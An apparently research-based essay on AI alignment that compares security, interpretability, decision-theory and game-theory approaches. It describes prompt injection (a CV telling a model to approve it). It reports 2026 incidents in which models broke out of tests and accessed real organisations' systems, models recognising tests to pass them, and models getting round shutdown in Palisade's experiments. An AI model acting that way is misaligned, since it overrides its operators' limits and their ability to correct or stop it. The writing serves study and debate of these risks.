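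In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, abandoned its assigned task and followed instructions in the text it was supposed to process. A day later the software engineer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The name recalls SQL injection, an old flaw in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database and the database runs it as a command.

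That week, Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) explained the resemblance, noting that many security exploits depend on a system treating a user's data as instructions. On the same day, Willison pointed out the difference in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*. He knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits, but he had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". Goodside and Willison had only public access to GPT-3, far less than its developers had. Security-minded engineers recognised the problem within days because their field already had a description of it.

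The most detailed official explanation of prompt injection is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who signs himself David C. He explains that a database handles instructions and data differently, so developers can mark a visitor's text as data and the database will never execute it. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains a sentence telling the model to approve it, nothing in the model's design marks the recruiter's sentence as an instruction and the candidate's as data. Developers can train a model to favour the recruiter's instruction, but David C thinks they may never be able to rule the problem out.

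He was writing for other security professionals. He had noticed that many of them misunderstood prompt injection because they assumed it was like SQL injection. Their training helped them recognise the problem, but it also led them to expect a remedy that does not exist. This is a mild case of trained incapacity, and it was another security engineer who pointed it out.

His own proposal also comes from security. A "confused deputy" is a program that someone with fewer powers tricks into misusing its own. Engineers can normally fix such a program, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so he proposes limiting the damage it can do. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should have no more power than a stranger has. If the remaining risk is too high, he thinks developers shouldn't use a language model for that job.

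AI companies were still working out how to talk about prompt injection. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, Willison complained mainly that the announcement included so little about it. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, then addressed it by name in a long post, as Willison (2025) reported in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them.

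### Is alignment a security problem?

Prompt injection has a human attacker. It is less obvious that security methods apply to an AI system that nobody is attacking.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier popularised the idea of a security mindset. He writes that good security professionals cannot walk into a shop without noticing how they might shoplift (quoted in the forum post *Security Mindset*). Yudkowsky, whose colleagues at MIRI had reasoned about worst cases for ideal agents, argued that people building advanced AI need the same mindset. In MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), he makes the case through a security expert called Coral.

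Coral considers a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, a random input has about a 1 in 10^2,300 chance of doing so. A billion random tests a second would not find a failure before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might find one quickly. Coral says the attacker matters less than optimisation, which is any process that systematically selects for particular outcomes. Such a process can reach states that the designers never imagined and that chance would never produce.

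This argument extends from security to AI because training is also a search. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar connection when they described adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, which can apply without an attacker. For example, OpenAI's boat-racing agent learned to circle a lagoon instead of finishing the race, though nobody was attacking the game.

Coral also distinguishes the security mindset from ordinary paranoia. A paranoid programmer imagines someone stealing the password file and hides it. A better designer stores only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can check but cannot unscramble, so the system no longer relies on the file staying secret. Yudkowsky applies this to an AI that might improve itself overnight. He argues that its designers should make it stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, so that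 their safety doesn't depend on guessing how fast it could improve.

His sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, argues that nobody can add robustness to a finished system, and that an outside adviser with little authority will not save a careless project. Both dialogues are fiction, though, and the character who doubts Coral rarely wins a point.

Alignment researcher Quintin Pope disputed the comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), arguing that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from other fields to apply. For example, engineers can swap neighbouring layers of some neural networks with little harm, but reordering the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually breaks it.

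Pope's main objection is that training has no adversary. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will adapt until it blocks almost none. But if an alignment technique produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, the training algorithm won't change its behaviour to defeat the technique. Pope accepts that users attack deployed models, but he points out that ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards its own weak points. People are not perfectly robust either, since torture or starvation could make almost anyone behave badly. He thinks perfect robustness matters less than whether an AI tries to avoid situations that would corrupt it.

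Pope is right that training, unlike a criminal, does not study the developers' defences and adapt to them. But this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about optimisation, because training can still find the gaps in a reward, as the previous section showed. The two are also partly discussing different percentages. Pope's 99% is the share of trained systems that turn out to have good values. A single system that behaves well in 99% of situations is much less reassuring, because it may meet millions of situations and some users will look for the ones where it behaves badly.

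Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of AISI, treats the disagreement as an open question about the world. In October 2025 he gave a talk introducing the Alignment Project, a programme to bring in experts from other fields. The talk, which Edmund Lau and others wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, described two extreme possibilities. In "Adversaria", capable systems find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a safety method has to survive the worst case. Partial solutions are dangerous there because they create false confidence. In "Basinland", training has many basins of attraction, which are regions a system tends to settle into, and developers who get close to a good one can rely on automated methods to reach it. Some errors are tolerable there, and several partial solutions can add up to a complete one.

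The security mindset is essential in Adversaria. In Basinland it is partly wasteful, because it would lead people to reject methods that work well enough in combination. Irving would still want monitoring there. Nobody knows which world we are in, and he thinks the answer may depend on how developers train and deploy their systems, so he recommends methods that would help in either. Too little caution in Adversaria could be fatal, which is far worse than the time and money wasted by being too cautious in Basinland.

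### AI agents that left their test environments

Several disclosures in the summer of 2026 gave the debate some evidence. Developers were testing how well their models could hack, using versions with reduced safeguards. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the answers to the test.

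Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake, rather than breaking out of the test environment. They had been told that they had no internet access. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real. Another suspected this but convinced itself otherwise, and the newest model stopped.

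Judged by average performance, the models behaved acceptably in 99.996% of 141,006 runs, but the six exceptions still left three organisations with intruders. The rate was far higher in one AISI test, where agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they didn't need to escape.

Security engineers already had methods for this risk. They isolate dangerous programs, use several layers of defence in case one fails, and watch for unusual activity. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of finding it. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody there noticed them until the review in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, admits that the company had relied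 largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic had temporarily moved about 150 engineers from its products to security, reliability and privacy, but that work had missed the tests, especially those run by outside partners. Its July report explains that a test environment can seem low-risk when everything inside it is fictional. It would be low-risk if the only danger were an outsider breaking in to steal something.

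Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By the end of August it blamed both poor operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. To investigate, its researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. The experiment suggests that reward hacking can lead to break-outs, but it does not prove that reward hacking caused the real ones.

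In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior". The phrase suggests a wish granted too literally, which is closer to a reinforcement learning researcher's idea of a faulty reward than to a security engineer's idea of an attacker.

The incidents weaken Pope's argument without refuting it. Models got past barriers that their developers had set, and no user had asked them to attack those particular organisations. But their test instructions were to hack something, and Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. Security engineers can now list the model itself as a possible attacker. A threat model also has to state what the attacker wants, though, and their methods don't let them determine that by looking inside a neural network.

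## Interpretability researchers: what happens inside the network

A security engineer who treats an AI model as a possible attacker has to infer its goals from its behavior. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to find those goals by examining the network's internal computations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an introduction for general readers, explains that this ought to be possible because anyone who runs the network can see every simulated neuron, every connection, and which neurons are active as it answers a question. However, all of this information consists of numbers that nobody has labelled.

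### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Chris Olah, one of the field's founders and a co-author of the 2016 list of concrete problems, started from curiosity as well as worry. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he says that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what neural networks do, everybody would rush to find out how.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, explains how Olah thought interpretability would help with safety, though Hubinger warned that the essay was his own interpretation of their discussions. Olah saw auditing as the main use. Before releasing a model, developers would inspect what it had learned, and if it had picked up a dangerous aim in place of the intended one, they would discard it and try again. Olah's team at OpenAI practised with an "auditing game". One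 researcher altered an image network, for example so that it labelled pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and another had to work out what had changed by studying the network's insides, without looking at its mistakes.

Interpretability researchers ask what a network computes, so they soon notice that it can behave well for the wrong reasons. Two networks can correctly label every test photograph of a dog, one by recognising dogs and the other by recognising the grass they stand on. Both networks get the same reward if it depends on results, but an interpretability researcher sees two different mechanisms.

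Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a more worrying case that Anthropic encountered in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. A team led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts and found a direction in that activity associated with awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that direction as the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. In such an experiment, it is hard to show that the change comes from the missing awareness and not from some side effect of the tampering.

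Researchers outside interpretability shared this worry. Christiano had warned in March 2019 that testing might select systems that were good at appearing well behaved. Hubinger had already worked on how a network could learn aims of its own, so he may have emphasised the part of Olah's thinking closest to his own work. Olah's group contributed a possible way to check for the problem, but also saw how it could backfire. In an earlier article that Hubinger quotes, Olah and his co-authors hoped to train models to make the right decisions "for the right reasons", but warned that a model trained to look right in their interface might fool them.

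Olah also questioned the assumption, shared by the economists, decision theorists and reinforcement learning researchers, that advanced AI would be an agent. He suggested using a network as a microscope instead. Developers would train it only to predict data, then look inside to see what it had learned about the world, and people would decide what to do. This idea comes naturally to someone whose work is looking inside networks. Olah agreed that such systems would probably lose out to agents commercially.

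### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a sentence is about boats. Researchers could find features easily if each had its own neuron, but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

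The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features, for dogs, boats and taxes, by giving each a direction in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for boats and (−0.5, −0.87) for taxes. Multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number for a feature and adding the results gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present.

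| Topics in the sentence | Activations | Dog reading | Boat reading | Tax reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dogs and boats | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the next layer ignores negative readings, it correctly identifies the topic of a sentence about dogs. If the sentence is about dogs and boats, it identifies both, but at half strength. If the sentence is about dogs, boats and taxes, the readings cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together, as with most topics in ordinary text. It would also explain why individual neurons are hard to interpret. The first neuron here, for example, goes up for dogs and down for both boats and taxes.

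A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the features again. It converts the activations into a longer list of numbers, called latents, and then rebuilds the activations from the latents. In a common version, training minimises:

loss = (error in the rebuilt activations)² + λ × (sum of the latents)

Latents cannot be negative, and λ sets how heavily their sum is penalised. An autoencoder that has found the three directions above can rebuild (1, 0) exactly by setting the dog latent to 1 and the others to 0, for a sum of 1. It can also set dogs to 2 and boats and taxes to 1 each, but then the sum is 4. The penalty favours the first solution, which makes the autoencoder sparse, with most latents at zero. The penalty also introduces an error. With λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the dog latent is 0.95, which rebuilds the activations slightly wrong. In real models the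 error is significant, and Google DeepMind sees no sign of it going away.

Training an autoencoder doesn't specify what its latents mean, so a researcher reads the passages on which a latent is most active, guesses a label, and ideally tests the guess by changing the latent. In a project that Google DeepMind supervised, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando found latents that seemed to be active only for people and things the model knew facts about. By changing them, they could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or say "I don't know" to an easy question. This is good evidence for the label, because the changes had the effects one would expect if it were correct. But researchers often judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active latents, and that score can improve without anyone understanding the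 model better.

### Older fields with the same problems

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, criticised this way of working in a 2023 series of essays called *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He thought researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they help engineers do something useful. In the instalment on blind spots, he argued that interpretability researchers in AI safety were too isolated from neighbouring fields and had given new names to old problems. Superposition, for instance, overlaps with disentanglement, the attempt to get each part of a network to represent one thing, which other machine learning researchers had already studied. The search for a deceptive model resembles the search for a trojan, which security researchers were already studying. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network and that appears only in response to a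 trigger.

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe traced the history of the split in *Mechanistic?* (2024). Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, were studying the insides of language models before a separate "mechanistic" community formed. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic". The narrower technical meaning requires a claim about what causes a model's behaviour, while the broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The two cultural meanings refer to the newer community and to interpretability research as a whole. Whether an experiment counted as mechanistic might therefore depend on who the researcher's colleagues were.

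Hubinger's account of Olah offers a partial defence. Machine learning gave academic credit mainly for beating benchmark records, so Olah founded a journal, Distill, that would also publish explanations and visualisations. He hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, because people who trace circuits in brains or pathways in cells already know how to do this sort of research. This explains why a new community needed its own journal, but not why its members overlooked people who were already studying language models.

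Interpretability researchers did acknowledge some of the earlier work they drew on. Anthropic's main early paper on sparse autoencoders had "dictionary learning", the older name for this kind of method, in its title. The communities have also become closer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers, including Casper, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and independent groups. But because of the split, researchers often failed to compare their new tools with simpler ones.

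### The hidden-objective audit

It is easier to test whether a tool reveals what a model has learned when researchers already know the answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic played a version of Olah's auditing game with a language model, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first taught the model about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws it had been taught about but not trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model as well as the specific exploits.

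Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the internal tools, so the difference in results can't be credited to the tools alone. A fairer test would have given one team the network without the data and another the data without the network. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which looks for passages with a similar meaning, was a good alternative to the autoencoder in this game. He concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, and that interpretability beats simpler methods on fewer tasks than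 he had thought. The experiment shows that an audit can find a planted objective and that internal tools can help, but not that the auditors needed them. An objective that nobody planted might leave fewer clues in the training data, which would make the internal tools more important.

Newer tools have done better on this point. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in writing and another to rebuild the activations from that description. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with sentences in place of latents. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the alternatives and could succeed without access to the training data. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool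 also detected cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

Because the descriptions are easy to read, people can easily trust them too much. Training rewards the pair of copies for rebuilding activations, so a description could help with that and still mislead a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training directly rewards accuracy, and they checked their case studies with other methods.

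### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting requests for harmful help. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation, then uses the weighted sum to classify a request as harmful or not.

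Some harmful requests in the test came with jailbreaks that the detectors had not seen in training, and some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to put an alarming sentence into capital letters. Smith and colleagues expected the autoencoder to do well on these unfamiliar cases because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn an accidental pattern in the training examples.

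The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar cases. A detector that used only one latent could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 latents fitted them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar cases, and retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder did help the researchers see that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets, and they removed these differences before the final comparison. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders at spotting such flaws too.

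Marks disputed what this showed. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might lose, because the test was about whether detectors work better when they depend on only a few concepts. He also thought that a probe used only to classify requests should not count as interpretability, so its success was evidence against interpretability in general, not autoencoders in particular. Another reader pointed out that the rebuilt activations contain less information than the originals, which puts the autoencoder at a disadvantage, and that the model's concept of harm might differ from the benchmark's, in which case a tool that correctly found the model's concept would score badly.

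These are reasonable objections to one experiment. A DeepMind researcher replied that the team had not changed its mind because of this experiment alone. Other attempts to use autoencoders had also failed, and more technical faults had come to light. The researcher added that if autoencoders were as useful as people hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". The team stopped prioritising basic research on autoencoders but kept them for exploring unexplained behaviour.

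### From full understanding to practical tasks

Dario Amodei was more optimistic. He wrote in 2025 that his company and the wider field had long hoped to build something like a very accurate MRI scanner that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", and that recent breakthroughs had convinced him they were on the right track.

Google DeepMind's team gave up that aim during 2025 and explained why in December. It was disappointed by progress on fully reverse-engineering networks, including its own, and decided to work directly on safety problems. Under the new approach, researchers choose a task that measures their progress, such as extracting a planted goal, and turn to complicated methods only when simple ones fail. The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and thought it would have learned faster by testing them on tasks. It did not ask others to stop pursuing a complete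 understanding of networks, but said that ambitious methods should be tested on the same tasks.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into components, and now prefers work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

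Lindsey gives two further reasons. First, Claude models had attacked real systems during tests, and someone had to find out why. Second, developers rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, and this method was becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

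Cammarata draws almost the opposite lesson from the same history. He thinks researchers gave up on the network's own neurons too early because they misread the evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in an image network where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. It was the only such circuit they published and the only one he ever saw, and he now believes that nothing in the network used the car feature supposedly stored in the dog neurons. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, he found at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron directions his team examined have one main job, though the exact number depends on what counts as one job. He calls his account a working hypothesis. The example of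 dogs, boats and taxes shows only that superposition is possible, and how much real networks depend on it is again an open question.

### Whether the methods or the problem set the agenda

The field's central worry has hardly changed since 2019, so autoencoders did not create it. But for a few years they strongly influenced how researchers addressed it. Researchers improved autoencoders according to standards specific to autoencoders, and were slow to ask whether a simpler tool would do. Google DeepMind admits that interpretability researchers, "including ourselves", have a strong bias towards fancy and intellectually satisfying techniques. This resembles Kaplan's law of the instrument, the tendency to use a favored tool whether or not it suits the problem.

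The team also says there was less to investigate in earlier models, which didn't scheme, recognise tests or cheat in interesting ways. This explains some of the change, but not why the comparison with linear probes came late. That comparison involved detecting harmful requests, which doesn't require a scheming model, so researchers could have run it soon after they had autoencoders for a capable chatbot. Casper, who had no better access to models than the companies did, had asked for practical tests in 2023. By the standard used for the other groups, this was a blind spot about how to judge the tools, not about which danger to look for.

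Researchers' methods still have some influence on which problems they choose. The Google DeepMind team advises researchers to choose problems according to their comparative advantage, and lists skill in working with a model's internals first. That may be a sensible division of labour if others take the remaining problems. The team is also willing to use other methods. When it investigated why a Gemini model sometimes resisted being shut down, it began by reading the model's written reasoning and changing the prompt, and found an explanation without examining the network.

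## The off switch, studied with four sets of methods

Economists, decision theorists and the other groups mostly chose different problems, so it is hard to tell how much their methods account for the differences between them. The problem of how to build an AI that lets people switch it off allows a fairer comparison, because researchers with three different sets of methods published on it within about two years, and others later ran tests on real models.

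The question of whether people could control a machine by switching it off is older than the field of AI alignment. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that this might not work on a capable machine, because almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. Stuart Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

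### Making the agent indifferent

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, approached the problem as decision theorists. Three of the four worked at MIRI, and the fourth was Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it, and they studied a small part of this, an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function that meets five criteria:

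1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or get others to press it.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

An obvious design gives the agent its ordinary utility function until someone presses the button, then one that rewards shutting down. The size of that reward is hard to set. If the agent expects 10 units of utility from its ordinary work and only 3 from shutting down, it gains by hiding the button or deceiving its programmers. If shutting down is worth 20, it gains by making them press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

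Soares and colleagues therefore examined a version of Armstrong's idea of utility indifference, which adds a correction whenever someone presses the button:

correction = (ordinary utility expected if nobody presses) − (shutdown utility expected if somebody does)

If the agent values continuing to run at 10 and shutting down at 3, the correction is 7, so it expects 10 either way and has no incentive to change the odds of a shutdown. The correction has to be updated as the agent's prospects change, because otherwise an agent that won the lottery would have something to lose by shutting down.

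This design meets the first criterion but fails the fourth. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery stop safely when someone presses the button takes a little effort, which helps only if someone does press it. But the correction compensates the agent for whatever it loses when the button is pressed, so the agent won't make the effort. Armstrong's original version avoids this fault but still leads the agent to take bad gambles.

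The second and third criteria fail because the agent, which expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, plans as if nobody ever will. Suppose it gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. An agent like this might gamble wildly and arrange its own shutdown every time it lost.

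Soares and colleagues thought a better account of hypothetical reasoning might fix the coin problem. The machinery problem looked harder because the compensation itself causes it, and they suggested that solving it might require abandoning utility maximisation.

### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley, who had criticised the coherence arguments for assuming complete preferences, proposed giving up completeness here too. He starts from a theorem that Thorstad (2026) explains and criticises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers what happens if nobody presses the button will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. One condition is that the agent does not mind tampering with the button as such.

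A safe agent therefore needs to have no preference either way. Exact indifference is fragile because a small bonus on one side creates a preference, but a preferential gap can remain despite the bonus. Under Thornley's rule, an agent should have preferences only between courses of events of equal length. It can prefer five steps with three coins to five steps with two coins, but it has no preference between running for two steps and running for five.

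Thorstad writes that Thornley and his collaborators trained agents in this way on small grid games in which the agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. The agents learned to choose each length about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as the chosen length allowed.

Thorstad objects that this wastes a lot of value. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 100. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects 100, while Thornley's agent picks a length at random and averages about 50. Thorstad compares this to someone who reasons that he would be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely. The loss is real, and Thornley's collaborators accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. But the proposal is meant to rule out agents that will go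 to great lengths to gain time for their tasks, so some loss is unavoidable. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley accepts it because the alternative is an agent that always does what people want. People may be unable to build one, and without a much better understanding of models' internals, it would be hard to tell whether they had.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* adds that the shutdown instruction should take absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. Soares and colleagues had warned that under a similar rule, an agent that must preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

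### A robot that is unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley used game theory and changed what the agent knows. In their game, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what the person values. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −8. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person never makes a mistake, waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because they will allow the plan only if it is good. The robot keeps its off switch because the person's decision gives it useful information.

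Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the plan is good or bad:

value of waiting = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 8 × p = 6 − 9.2p

Waiting beats acting only if p is below about 0.35. If the person decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 1.4, and the robot does better by ignoring them. A robot that is certain its plan is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting, even if the person never errs. If the person errs one time in ten, waiting lowers its expected payoff by 1 unit. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a person who communicates preferences to the robot. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain.

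The same trade-off appears when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more realistically, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They accept that deference is sometimes wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it then couldn't choose a sensible plan to propose.

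The robot's uncertainty also has to be accurate. Suppose the true odds are still 60 to 40, but the robot puts the chance that its plan is good at 95%. It then values acting at 9.1 and waiting at 9.5 − 9.9p, so it will override anyone it expects to be wrong more than about 4% of the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which reviews the conditions for the result, credits Carey with the point that a robot with wrong beliefs about people's values or rationality can resist correction even within this framework. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limitation, which is that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only from the off switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and decide for itself.

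Soares and colleagues had considered uncertainty before the game existed and dismissed it. They imagined an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The agent is uncertain about the facts but not about the formula it maximises, so it would not treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that the formula is wrong. The game excludes this case by assuming that the robot aims at the person's real utility. The decision theorists had thus already identified the main gap in the game-theoretic solution, although they did not see how much uncertainty could achieve where that assumption holds.

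Thorstad uses the same idea against Thornley's theorem. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on would do harm, so an agent that cares what people want has a reason to obey, much as Thorstad's dog drops something disgusting when told to. This reply works only if the agent does care, which is the main point in dispute.

### Learning despite interruptions

Reinforcement learning researchers worried instead that repeated interruptions would distort what an agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in, although nobody wanted that. A cleverer robot might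 learn to disable its off switch.

Their solution is to treat an interruption as an action that the operator forces on the robot, and to make sure that it learns as if it will never be interrupted again. Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Two standard ones, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of each action and move the estimate towards a target after every step:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

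Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

When the operator forces the robot to stop, Q-learning still updates its estimate using the best action the robot could have taken, so its estimate for the outdoor job stays at 1. Sarsa uses the forced action, so its estimate falls towards 0.5. A small change fixes this by having Sarsa use the action that the robot's own policy would have chosen whenever an interruption occurs. The proofs hold only in the long run, and they require interruptions to be infrequent enough at first for the robot to explore.

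MIRI's *New paper* (2016) welcomed this as "a new angle of attack" on corrigibility, but the approach covers a narrower problem. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already written a correct reward function, so they leave out the most common reason for wanting an off switch, which is that the reward function may be wrong. They also say it is unclear whether their approach extends to policy-search methods, which include the policy-gradient algorithms behind chatbots. And an agent that expects no more interruptions won't prepare for them. If a robot shuts down at 2 a.m. every night, its owner would want it to put down whatever it is carrying first, but Orseau and Armstrong say this might need a completely different solution.

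### Shutdown tests on language models

By 2025 researchers could try switching off real AI agents. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%.

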